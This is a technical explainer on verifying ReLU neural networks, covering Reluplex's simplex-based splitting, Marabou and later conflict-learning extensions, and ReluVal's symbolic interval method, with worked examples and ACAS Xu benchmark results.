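Reluplex delays splitting on ReLUs because each split turns one query into two. It first ignores the ReLUs and looks for values that satisfy every linear equation and inequality in the query. It then checks which ReLU constraints those values violate and tries to repair them one at a time. It splits on a ReLU only if its constraint keeps being violated after repairs. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", the standard method for linear programs, which performs most of the computation.

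### The simplex method

People usually use the simplex method to find the best solution of a linear program, such as the cheapest production plan. Reluplex needs only the first phase of simplex, which finds a solution that satisfies the constraints or shows that none exists.

Every variable has a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and either bound may be infinite. The solver replaces an inequality such as x + z ≥ 1.5 with an equation, s = x + z, and a bound on the new variable, s ≥ 1.5. The equations form the *tableau*. Each row has one *basic* variable on the left and only *non-basic* variables on the right. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds.

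If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver *updates* it by moving it back into range and adjusting the basic variables to keep the equations true. The solver cannot move a basic variable directly, because its row determines its value. It first has to *pivot*, or swap the basic variable with a non-basic one from the same row. It solves the row for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into the remaining rows. The non-basic variable must have slack, meaning that it can move in the direction that helps without leaving its own bounds. If a basic variable is out of bounds and nothing in its row has slack, the *failure* rule applies and the answer is UNSAT. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

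Suppose x and z each lie between 0 and 1, and s = x + z must be at least 1.5. All three start at 0, so s is too low. The solver pivots s with x, which gives x = s − z, and updates s to 1.5. Now x is 1.5, which is too high. The solver pivots x with z, which gives z = s − x, and updates x to 1. Then z is 0.5, and every bound holds.

If s must be at least 2.5 instead, the same steps end with x = 1 and z = 1.5. To lower z, the solver would have to lower s or raise x, but s is already at its minimum and x at its maximum. The last row, z = s − x, proves that no solution exists, because z must be at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 but may not exceed 1.

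### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the incoming sum and f for the output. The equations for the preceding layer contain b, and those for the next layer contain f, so all of them are linear and fit into the tableau. The tableau omits only the requirement that f = max(0, b). Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs that must eventually satisfy this requirement. A pair may violate it temporarily, just as a variable in the simplex method may temporarily be out of bounds.

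Reluplex can repair a broken pair either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to the current value of f. The variable being changed must be non-basic, so another rule allows a pivot first. A repair may push other variables out of bounds, and bringing them back with the simplex rules may break another pair.

Katz and colleagues work through a query on their small network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output y. The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. The equations are

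a₁ = b₁ − x,  a₂ = b₂ + x,  a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are extra variables whose lower and upper bounds are both 0. (As printed, the last equation adds the hidden values, so the network computes |x| and not x, as the text of the paper has it. Between 0 and 1 the two are the same.) At the start a₁, a₂ and a₃ are basic. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Still wrong |
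|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

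In step 1, Reluplex updates y to 0.5, which also raises a₃. In step 2, it pivots a₃ with f₁, so that f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃, and resets a₃ to 0. Every variable is now within its bounds, so an ordinary linear solver would stop here. But the first ReLU has an incoming sum of 0 and an output of 0.5, which violates its constraint. Step 3 repairs this by raising b₁ to 0.5, which moves a₁ away from 0. In step 4, Reluplex pivots a₁ with x and resets a₁ to 0, which changes the input to 0.5 and moves a₂ away from 0. In step 5, it pivots a₂ with b₂ and resets a₂ to 0, so b₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU already outputs 0, as it should for a negative sum, so the answer is SAT, with the input 0.5. Reluplex did not have to decide in advance which ReLU was active.

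After step 2, Reluplex could have made the other repair, setting f₁ to 0 instead of raising b₁. That would have lowered y to 0, which is out of bounds. The simplex rules could then have raised y and f₁ back to 0.5, where the repair started, and the solver could have repeated this cycle forever.

Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair and splits on the pair when the count reaches a limit. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five because that worked well in their experiments. The split creates two copies of the query. One assumes the ReLU is active (b ≥ 0 and f = b), and the other assumes it is inactive (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

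### How one split can settle many ReLUs

The property from the first section, that |x| is at most 1.5 for inputs from −1 to 1, needs such a split. A counterexample would have y ≥ 1.5. Reluplex can find values for f₁ and f₂ that add up to 1.5, but repairing one pair always breaks the other because b₁ and b₂ always have opposite signs.

Suppose Reluplex splits on the first ReLU. In the active case b₁ ≥ 0, and the tableau from step 5 above contains the row b₂ = −b₁ + a₁ + a₂. Since a₁ and a₂ are 0, b₂ cannot be positive, so the second ReLU is inactive and f₂ = 0. Then y = f₁ = b₁ = x, which is at most 1 and contradicts y ≥ 1.5. In the inactive case f₁ = 0, so y = f₂, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the property holds, and Reluplex did not need to split on the second ReLU.

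The calculation with b₂ is an example of *bound tightening*. To find an upper bound for a basic variable, Reluplex takes its row and substitutes the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. It keeps the result if it is lower than the current bound. Lower bounds work the same way with the roles reversed. Pivoting can make the bounds tighter because it produces rows that link variables that did not appear together in the original equations. Here the useful row links two nodes in the same layer, which only passing ranges forward from layer to layer would never do.

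Bound tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly. It is worth the time in Reluplex because each ReLU it fixes as active or inactive could otherwise have doubled the remaining work. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and tightened bounds across the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

If the solver derives a lower bound for a variable that exceeds its upper bound, the current case is impossible and the solver has to go back and try another. The cause may lie further back than the latest split. Katz and colleagues give the example of eight nested splits in which the contradiction follows directly from the fifth but is found only after the eighth. If Reluplex undid only the eighth split, it would meet the same contradiction in the other half of that split, and then again for the seventh and the sixth. Tracing the contradiction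 to its source, known as *conflict analysis*, lets it drop the last three splits at once and try the other half of the fifth, which is called *back-jumping*.

Reluplex can also try to save splits by rounding a bound that is close to zero. If the lower bound of b is just below zero, say −0.0001, it can set the bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This only leaves some inputs out of the search, so any counterexample it finds is real. If it finds none, it has to restore the original bound and search the slightly larger region.

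### Why the calculus is sound and complete

Katz and colleagues present these rules as a calculus, a set of permitted steps that a solver may take in any order, and any answer it returns is correct. For SAT, this follows from what the rules preserve and when the solver can stop. Pivots only rewrite the equations, updates keep them true, and no rule loosens a bound. The solver can answer SAT only when every bound and every ReLU pair holds, so its final values also satisfy the original query.

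An UNSAT answer is correct because the solver could not close every case if a counterexample existed. The counterexample's values would satisfy the equations, so they would also respect every bound that the solver derives from those equations. When the solver splits on a ReLU, the counterexample's value of b is either at least 0 or at most 0, so the counterexample remains in at least one of the two cases. The failure rule cannot close that case by mistake. If a basic variable is below its lower bound, its value in the counterexample must be higher, so some non-basic variable in its row must also have a different value there, in the direction that raises the basic variable. Since that value is within bounds, the non-basic variable has slack, and the failure rule does not apply.

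Completeness requires that some sequence of steps always reaches an answer. One such sequence splits on every ReLU first, then runs the simplex method on each resulting linear program, using a pivot rule that prevents cycling. This is slow because it tries every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, but it finishes. The strategy that Katz and colleagues used also finishes, because the limit on repairs eventually forces a split and there are only finitely many ReLUs to split on.

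The 2017 proof has a small gap. As printed, the splitting rule changes only the bound on b and does not add f = b or f = 0. Even after every split, f could still differ from max(0, b), so a solution of the linear program might not be a solution of the query. The proof works once these equations are added, and a later version of the calculus includes them. The theorems also assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its numbers, so even the corrected proof does not guarantee that the program's answers are right.

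### The mixed-integer alternative

Instead of building a special solver, one can translate each ReLU into a form that existing optimisation software accepts. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole values. Give each ReLU a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive, and choose a constant M larger than any value that b or f can reach. The ReLU then becomes five inequalities:

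- f ≥ 0
- f ≤ M·d
- b ≤ M·d
- f − b ≤ M·(1 − d)
- b − f ≤ M·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last two constraints force f = b, and the terms with M·d allow any value up to M. If d = 0, the second constraint forces f = 0 and the third forces b ≤ 0, while the last two have no effect. Katz and colleagues used two such variables per ReLU, one the opposite of the other, with the same meaning.

Software for mixed-integer programs usually starts by solving the linear program in which d can take any value between 0 and 1, and branches on d only if it has to. How much the linear program can rule out depends heavily on M. Adding the second and fourth inequalities gives 2f ≤ b + M, or f ≤ (b + M)/2. In the |x| network with inputs from −1 to 1, M = 1 is large enough, so f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is at most 1, which proves the property without branching. With M = 1000, the same calculation only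 bounds the output by 1000.

Katz and colleagues describe their M as very large. Gurobi, the commercial optimiser they used for this comparison, might have done better with an M fitted to each ReLU.

### What Reluplex could prove in 2017

The first experiment in the Reluplex paper used eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks to check whether some output could reach a given value. It tested Gurobi and four satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide formulas combining logic with, for example, arithmetic. Each solver had four hours per query.

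| Solver | Queries solved | Seconds for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 8, 2, 7, 7, 93, 4, 7, 9 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1, 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| CVC4 | 0 | |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the queries that Gurobi solved. According to its logs, it finished quickly whenever it didn't have to branch and ran out of time whenever it did. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. All eight queries were satisfiable, so this experiment compared the solvers only at finding solutions, not at proving that none exist.

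The ten properties tested both. For each group of networks, the table lists the total time and number of splits, and the greatest depth of nested splits, averaged over the group.

| Property | Networks | Result | Seconds | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | holds | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 1 | 4 | timeout | | | |
| 2 | 1 | holds | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| 2 | 35 | counterexample | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
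| 3 | 42 | holds | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4 | 42 | holds | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | holds | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6 | 1 | holds | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | timeout | | | |
| 8 | 1 | counterexample | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | 1 | holds | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10 | 1 | holds | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

Across 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36, and timed out on five. Excluding the timeouts, the runs took about ten days in total. The networks had 300 ReLUs in six layers, much larger than the networks earlier tools had handled, which had a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

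One entry looks like a misprint. It lists 463 seconds and 88,388 splits for the single proof of property 2, or about 190 splits per second, while every other row works out to between two and five.

Property 1 took 2.7 hours per network on average. The search went 47 splits deep. A full tree of that depth would have about 140 trillion leaves, but the actual trees were far smaller, so most branches must have closed early.

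Queries over input regions of similar size can take very different amounts of time. The boxes for properties 3 and 9 each fill about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the domain, but property 3 took 11 minutes per network and property 9 took nearly 28 hours on its one network. Part of the reason may be what counts as a counterexample. A counterexample to property 3 must score COC lower than all four other advisories, so the solver can rule out a case by showing that one of those four conditions fails. A counterexample to property 9 needs only one advisory to score lower than strong left, so the solver has to exclude four possible violations.

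The most useful counterexample was to Property 8, which allows only COC or weak left. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was neither of these and differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already pointed to this kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

### From Reluplex to Marabou

Reluplex's successor is Marabou, an open-source verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex and has since changed fundamentally. The outer structure is still recognisable. Marabou turns a query into linear equations, bounds and a list of ReLU pairs. It has its own simplex engine, although users can plug in Gurobi instead. It tightens bounds as it goes and puts off splitting. A July 2026 tutorial, *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac,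 2026), describes a basic loop much like Reluplex's: find values that satisfy the linear constraints, check the ReLUs, and split if some are wrong.

By default, Marabou now uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of repairing the pairs one by one. DeepSoI, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022), adds up the errors of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero while keeping the linear constraints satisfied. In the worked example, each ReLU's error is f − max(0, b), and the two errors add up to y − |x|. After step 2 that total is 0.5, and it falls steadily to 0 as x rises from 0 to 0.5. DeepSoI cannot set f₁ to 0, the repair that made Reluplex loop, because that would push y out of bounds. With many ReLUs the total can have several local minima, so DeepSoI makes some choices at random. If the total gets stuck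 above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates has the greatest effect on the total.

Marabou 2.0 also reduces the computation needed for each split. The active case needs the equation f = b, and adding an equation to the tableau during the search forces the simplex engine to recompute the tableau. Marabou instead introduces a variable a = f − b, with a ≥ 0, for each ReLU at the start. It makes the ReLU active by lowering the upper bound of a to 0, and inactive by lowering the upper bound of f to 0. Making or undoing a split then changes only bounds. In the developers' measurements, this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

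Marabou's largest addition to Reluplex is a component that records the network's layout. Reluplex worked only from a list of equations and derived its bounds from the rows of the tableau. At every new case, Marabou also calculates bounds layer by layer from the inputs to the outputs and passes them to the search. If the network has ten inputs or fewer, as the ACAS Xu networks do, its parallel mode by default divides the input region among the processors instead of splitting on ReLUs. Another mode tightens the bounds and then passes the whole query to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, because Marabou's own search and mixed-integer programming each do well on some queries where the other does badly.

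The developers ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

### Remembering contradictions

Back-jumping uses a contradiction once, to leave the current branch. Modern solvers for logical formulas also record it, so that they don't run into the same contradiction elsewhere. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) brought this technique to Marabou by connecting it to CaDiCaL, a solver for true-or-false formulas. CaDiCaL tracks which ReLUs the search has assumed to be active or inactive, and Marabou does the arithmetic.

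When Marabou finds that a case is impossible, it has a combination of equations and bounds that contradict each other, like the row z = s − x in the simplex example. PICID works backwards from that combination to find which assumptions led to the contradiction. Suppose the search has made eight assumptions and the contradiction depends only on the second and the fifth. PICID records a *conflict clause*, which rules out those two being true together, and the search skips every later case that contains both.

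The solver can reuse such clauses in later queries. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, point out that if a combination of ReLU states is impossible for all inputs in a region, it is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. People often run a series of queries over nested regions, for example when they shrink the neighbourhood of an input to find out how far local robustness extends. Reusing the clauses made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster on such tasks.

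PICID learns from a contradiction only after the search reaches it. The method in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) learns before the search starts. It assumes each unstable ReLU to be active and then inactive, and quickly tightens the bounds each time. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other state throughout the region. If an assumption determines the state of another ReLU, the method records the implication. In the |x| network, it would immediately find that if the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive.

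On their ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 minutes each, this raised the number of proofs from 99 to 124 and reduced the timeouts from 40 to 15. The average proof took 76 seconds instead of 142, and the advance work used less than 3% of the running time. Marabou found 24 counterexamples with or without the technique, but took about twice as long on average with it.

General-purpose SMT solvers still perform worse than specialized ones. Isac and colleagues report that CVC5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours. They also compared verifiers on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 90-minute limit, using versions that produce checkable proofs. Marabou settled 127 queries, PICID 137, and PICID with 16 processor cores 155. NeuralSAT, which also learns from contradictions, settled all 180, and its proofs took 76 seconds on average, compared with 631 for PICID without the extra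 cores. Isac and colleagues think PICID does worse because it omits fast bounding methods, which it leaves out because their results are hard to turn into detailed proofs.

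## How do interval methods such as ReluVal prove the same properties?

Wang and colleagues published ReluVal a year after Reluplex. Without solving any linear programs, it computes a range that contains every output the network can produce from a given box of inputs. If that range lies inside the output region, the property holds. If it does not, ReluVal cuts the box in half and tries again on each half.

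### Arithmetic on ranges

Ramon Moore introduced interval analysis in 1959 to control the errors in computed results, according to Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen (2002), in *Introduction to Interval Analysis*. The interval [a, b] stands for all the numbers from a to b, and an operation on intervals returns an interval that contains every possible result:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
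- w × [a, b] = [wa, wb] if w is positive, and [wb, wa] if w is negative
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

A ReLU network only adds, multiplies by fixed weights, and replaces negative values with zero. All of these operations work on intervals, so one can run the network on intervals instead of numbers. Each step keeps every possible value, so the final interval contains every output the network can produce from the input intervals. It may also contain values that the network never produces.

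Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy steering network. The input x, the distance to an intruder, lies in [4, 6], and y, the angle of its approach, lies in [1, 5]. One hidden node computes 2x + 3y and the other x + y. Both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. The output is the first sum minus the second, and it must be at most 20.

| Method | First hidden node | Second hidden node | Output |
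|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| Symbolic intervals | 2x + 3y | x + y | x + 2y, so [6, 16] |
| Plain intervals, y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| Plain intervals, y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

Plain intervals cannot prove the requirement, because they give an upper bound of 22 and the limit is 20. The output could reach 22 only if x = 6 and y = 5 at the first node and x = 4 and y = 1 at the second, which is impossible because both nodes receive the same inputs. The ranges do not record this shared dependence, which is the *dependency problem* that also arose in the |x| network.

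The table shows two ways to tighten the output range. If we keep the formulas and subtract them before substituting the input ranges, we get x + 2y, whose range is exactly [6, 16]. Alternatively, we can split the range of y at 3 and compute the output range for each half. Together, the halves give [2, 20], which is just tight enough to prove the property.

### Carrying formulas through the network

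ReluVal combines the two remedies. For each node it keeps a lower and an upper expression, both linear in the network's inputs, and the node's true value always lies between them. In the first hidden layer the two expressions are the same before the ReLU. For a later node that computes the sum s = Σ wᵢhᵢ + c, the rules are

upper(s) = Σ (positive wᵢ) · upper(hᵢ) + Σ (negative wᵢ) · lower(hᵢ) + c,

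lower(s) = Σ (positive wᵢ) · lower(hᵢ) + Σ (negative wᵢ) · upper(hᵢ) + c.

The rules treat positive and negative weights separately because a node with a negative weight lowers the sum most when its value is highest.

At each ReLU, ReluVal calculates the lowest value of the lower expression and the highest value of the upper expression over the box. This is easy for a linear expression: for each input, one takes whichever end of its interval is worse. There are then three cases:

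- If the lowest value is at least 0, the ReLU is active and both expressions pass through unchanged.
- If the highest value is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive and both expressions become 0.
- Otherwise the ReLU is unstable. The lower expression becomes 0. The upper expression survives only if it is never negative in the box; if it can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its highest value, a constant.

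A ReLU's output is never below 0, so an expression that can fall below 0 cannot be its upper bound and must be replaced with a constant. But this loses the bound's dependence on the inputs.

A small change to the example shows how much this can loosen the bounds. If the second hidden node computes x + y − 7, which ranges from −2 to 4, its ReLU is unstable, so ReluVal replaces the ReLU's output with the interval [0, 4]. The network's output then lies between 2x + 3y − 4 and 2x + 3y, which gives [7, 27], the same range as plain intervals give. The true range is [11, 23]. If we split the range of y at 3, the ReLU is active throughout the upper half, where the output is x + 2y + 7 and the computed maximum is 23, which is exact. The lower half still has an unstable ReLU, but its computed maximum is 21.

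### Cutting the box

When the bounds do not prove the property, ReluVal runs the network on a sample input, by default the middle of the box. If the output violates the property, the sample is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, ReluVal cuts one input's interval in half and repeats the calculation on both boxes, until it has proved the property on every box, found a counterexample or reached a preset limit. This is a form of *branch and bound*, which splits a query, bounds the output in each part, and discards the parts whose bounds prove the property. Reluplex also splits queries, but on ReLUs rather than inputs. Cutting an input's interval narrows the range of every node that depends on that input, and can determine whether many ReLUs are active or inactive at once.

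The spike network from the first section is a good test because its output exceeds 0.5 only for inputs between 0.5035 and 0.5045. The first midpoint, 0.5, gives an output of 0. On the left half all three ReLUs are inactive, which proves that half. The next cut, at 0.75, leaves a right-hand piece where all three are active and the formulas cancel to 0, whereas plain intervals would give [−500, 500]. Only the box just to the right of 0.5 remains unproven. The procedure keeps halving it, and the eighth midpoint, 0.50390625, gives an output of 0.906, which exceeds 0.5.

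With several inputs, it matters which one ReluVal cuts. To choose, ReluVal works backwards through the network to find an interval that contains the slope of the output with respect to each input. An active ReLU contributes a slope of 1, an inactive one 0, and an unstable one the interval [0, 1]. ReluVal then multiplies each input's steepest possible slope by the width of its interval and cuts the input with the largest product. Multiplying by the width also lets it compare inputs in different units, such as feet and radians. In the steering example, the slopes are 1 for x and 2 for y, the widths are 2 and 4, and the products are 2 and 8, so ReluVal would cut y. Cutting x at 5 instead would give [1, 21] with plain intervals, which would not prove the property.

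Unlike this formula, the printed pseudocode uses the upper end of the slope interval instead of the largest absolute slope, so it would rank an input with a steep negative slope last. That could slow the search but could not make an answer wrong.

ReluVal also uses the slopes to avoid cutting some intervals. If the slope for an input is positive throughout the box, or negative throughout, the output reaches its extremes at the two ends of that input's interval, so ReluVal replaces the interval with its two end values. In the steering example both slopes are positive, so the output is highest at x = 6 and y = 5. Evaluating the network at that point gives 16, which proves the requirement.

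Checking only the ends of an input's range is safe for a property with a single inequality, but it can miss counterexamples that must satisfy several inequalities at once. Wang and colleagues' justification, that no value in between can violate the property unless one of the ends does, therefore fails for property 3, whose counterexamples must satisfy four. If one inequality holds only below 0.6 and another only above 0.4, a point in the middle satisfies both, but neither end does. For such properties, checking the ends still gives safe bounds on each inequality separately.

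Each box can be checked independently, so different processors can work on different boxes. But some boxes need far more cuts than others, and at first most of the processors were idle while a few finished the hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore added a scheme that moves unfinished boxes to idle processors during the run.

### Does the cutting always finish?

Wang and colleagues prove that cutting can make the computed range as accurate as one likes. If we divide the interval of every input into N equal parts, the combined output range is wider than the true one by at most

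2Lw/N,

where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant for which the computed output range of any smaller box is at most L times as wide as that box. With plain intervals, the steering example gives the range [6 − 6/N, 16 + 6/N], so the excess is 12/N. Here L is 7 and w is 4, the width of the widest input, and the theorem allows up to 56/N.

This L is a property of the interval calculation rather than of the network itself. The steering network's true output range is at most 3 times as wide as the box, but interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it adds the absolute values of weights whose effects partly cancel in the network. Wang and colleagues expect fast convergence for stable networks because those networks have low Lipschitz constants. However, a network whose output barely changes with its input can still have a large L, which weakens this argument.

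The formula also omits the number of boxes, which is Nᵈ when each of d inputs is divided into N parts. The union printed in the proof includes only the N boxes along the diagonal, which cover just a fraction of the input region, but the theorem requires all Nᵈ. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, halving the excess takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many boxes, and N = 100 means ten billion. ReluVal needs far fewer in practice because it splits only the boxes that it has not yet settled.

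More seriously, shrinking the excess towards zero is not enough if the property holds with no margin. Consider a network with one input that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 1 − 2·ReLU(x)

for x from −1 to 2. This equals −|x|, so the requirement f(x) ≤ 0 always holds, with equality at 0. In any box that has 0 in its interior, the second ReLU is unstable and ReluVal replaces its output with an interval starting at 0. The upper bound on f is then the right-hand end of the box, which is positive. The cuts fall at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125, −0.0625 and so on, but never exactly at 0. In exact arithmetic there is always one box left, however long the program runs. Reluplex would need one split on the second ReLU.

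Splitting the input region is therefore not a complete method under the definition in the first section. It still settles every query in which the property holds with some margin, and every query in which some input produces an output strictly outside the permitted region. In the second case, a continuous network also violates the property on a small patch around that input, and some midpoint eventually falls in that patch.

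In one experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and used ReluVal to map where the advisory was strong right as the fifth varied. On one network, with the distance running from 400 to 10,000 feet, ReluVal proved that the advisory was strong right throughout 163,915 small intervals, found a counterexample in each of 98,229 others, and left one unresolved. The advisory was strong right up to 6,402 feet and different beyond that. In a second test, the failures formed two ranges with two boundaries inside the region, and two intervals remained unresolved. A third test had one boundary and one unresolved interval. The unresolved intervals are presumably those that contain the boundaries, where the two best scores are equal and there is no margin.

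### The ten properties again

Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal and Reluplex on all ten ACAS Xu properties. The times are totals over the networks in each row.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | more than 443,561 | 14,603 | more than 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 2 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 32 |
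| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7 | 1 | more than 86,400 | 9,240 | more than 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

ReluVal finished property 1 on all 45 networks in about four hours, while Reluplex ran for over five days without finishing. ReluVal was 200 times faster on average, according to the paper, but the speedup varies so much between properties that the average is not very informative. The median speedup over these ten properties is about 31 times. Reluplex's total time is only about six times ReluVal's, because property 2 took up two thirds of ReluVal's total.

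The ratio for property 8 is probably too low, because Reluplex's time of 43,200.01 seconds is almost exactly twelve hours and looks like a time limit. Katz and colleagues needed 40,102 seconds for this property, and on most other properties Reluplex took 12 to 24% longer in the new runs than in theirs. At that rate, it would have taken more than twelve hours on property 8.

ReluVal divides its work among processors, and Reluplex does not. The ReluVal paper mentions a machine with 8 cores in its abstract and one with 16 in its implementation section. On either machine, ReluVal could have used many times as much computation as Reluplex on property 2, where their times were equal. It could also have used more on properties 3 and 9, because its speedups of 2 and 7 times are smaller than the number of cores.

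*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), a later comparison, tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. It ran ReluVal on eight processors and Reluplex as a single process, with a time limit of five hours per network.

| Property | Reluplex (seconds) | Reluplex timeouts | ReluVal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 462,208 | 17 | 467 |
| 2 | more than 153,292 | 2 | 28,019 |
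| 3 | 28,454 | 0 | 759 |
| 4 | 11,880 | 0 | 56 |

Even if we multiply ReluVal's times by eight, it wins easily on properties 1, 3 and 4. On property 2 it might not.

ReluVal was about 31 times faster on property 1 here than in its own paper. The new times for properties 1, 3 and 4 are close to the 459, 601 and 55 seconds that *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) reports for ReluVal's successor, Neurify. Perhaps the public version of ReluVal included some of Neurify's improvements by then.

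### Why some properties take so much longer

The size of the input region does not explain ReluVal's running times. Property 6 covers about 0.05% of its network's domain and took 47 seconds, while Property 9 covers a region thousands of times smaller and took over four hours.

The margin between the network's outputs and the forbidden ones explains more. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak et al., 2020), which compares several later verifiers, points out that an interval method can prove a property from very coarse bounds when this margin is wide. Property 1 forbids COC scores above 1500, and the paper notes that on the first of the 45 networks this output always stays below 1. The two figures may be on different scales, since 1500 becomes 3.99 in rescaled units, but the margin is wide either way. Property 1 was so hard for Reluplex because the solver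 had to deal with many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs across a large input box, however far away the limit was.

ReluVal's running time on property 2 varied widely between networks. In the 2020 comparison, it needed less than 0.2 seconds on about 30 of the 45 networks, where a midpoint it tested early was a counterexample. Three networks took up 98% of the total time. The property holds on two of them, and the proofs took 1.7 and 2.2 hours. The property fails on the third (strong right as the previous advisory, τ = 5), but ReluVal took 3.8 hours to find a counterexample. Reluplex reported one on the same network in 89 seconds.

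### Which answers did ReluVal give?

The table in the ReluVal paper lists running times but not whether each property holds. Katz and colleagues had already found a counterexample to property 8, and to property 2 on most networks. Wang and colleagues' statement that ReluVal "can provide formal guarantees for all 15 properties" therefore cannot mean that all 15 hold. The 15 are the original ten and five of their own.

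Property 7, which forbids strong turns, is the most important case because Reluplex had timed out on it. The property is false, and Bak et al. report that Neurify found a violation in 804 seconds. Their own tool, nnenum, which works through the patterns of active and inactive ReLUs one by one, took 5,948 seconds and explored hundreds of millions of patterns before it found a violation. If ReluVal answered correctly, it spent the 9,240 seconds finding a counterexample, not proving the property.

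The highest ratio in the paper, 24,580, probably belongs to a counterexample too. It comes from property 12, one of the added properties, which requires COC to have the *lowest* score on a single network over the input box of property 1. ReluVal settled this in 0.104 seconds. A proof that COC scores lowest would also prove property 2, which says that COC does not score highest, but ReluVal took 1.7 hours on property 2 for that network in the 2020 comparison.

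The ReluVal paper wrongly states that one network has no counterexample to property 2. Wang and colleagues left two networks out of their tests of this property because rounding errors had caused Reluplex to return false counterexamples on them, and they state in a footnote that neither network has a real one. Results from later tools confirm this for one of the two. On the other, both nnenum and ReluVal itself found a counterexample, though ReluVal needed 3.8 hours.

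Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which follows the network's gradients from a starting point towards a violation. On 40 ACAS Xu queries that have counterexamples, the attack found 6 with 10 starting points per query and 24 with 50, whereas ReluVal found all 40. If the queries were chosen using ReluVal's own results, its perfect score is weak evidence of how reliably it finds violations, but the attack's failures still show how often a gradient-based search can miss them.

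### Which of the techniques matter?

Wang and colleagues measured how much each technique reduced the depth of the cutting and the running time.

| Technique | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the input by slope and width | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.50% | 16.91% |

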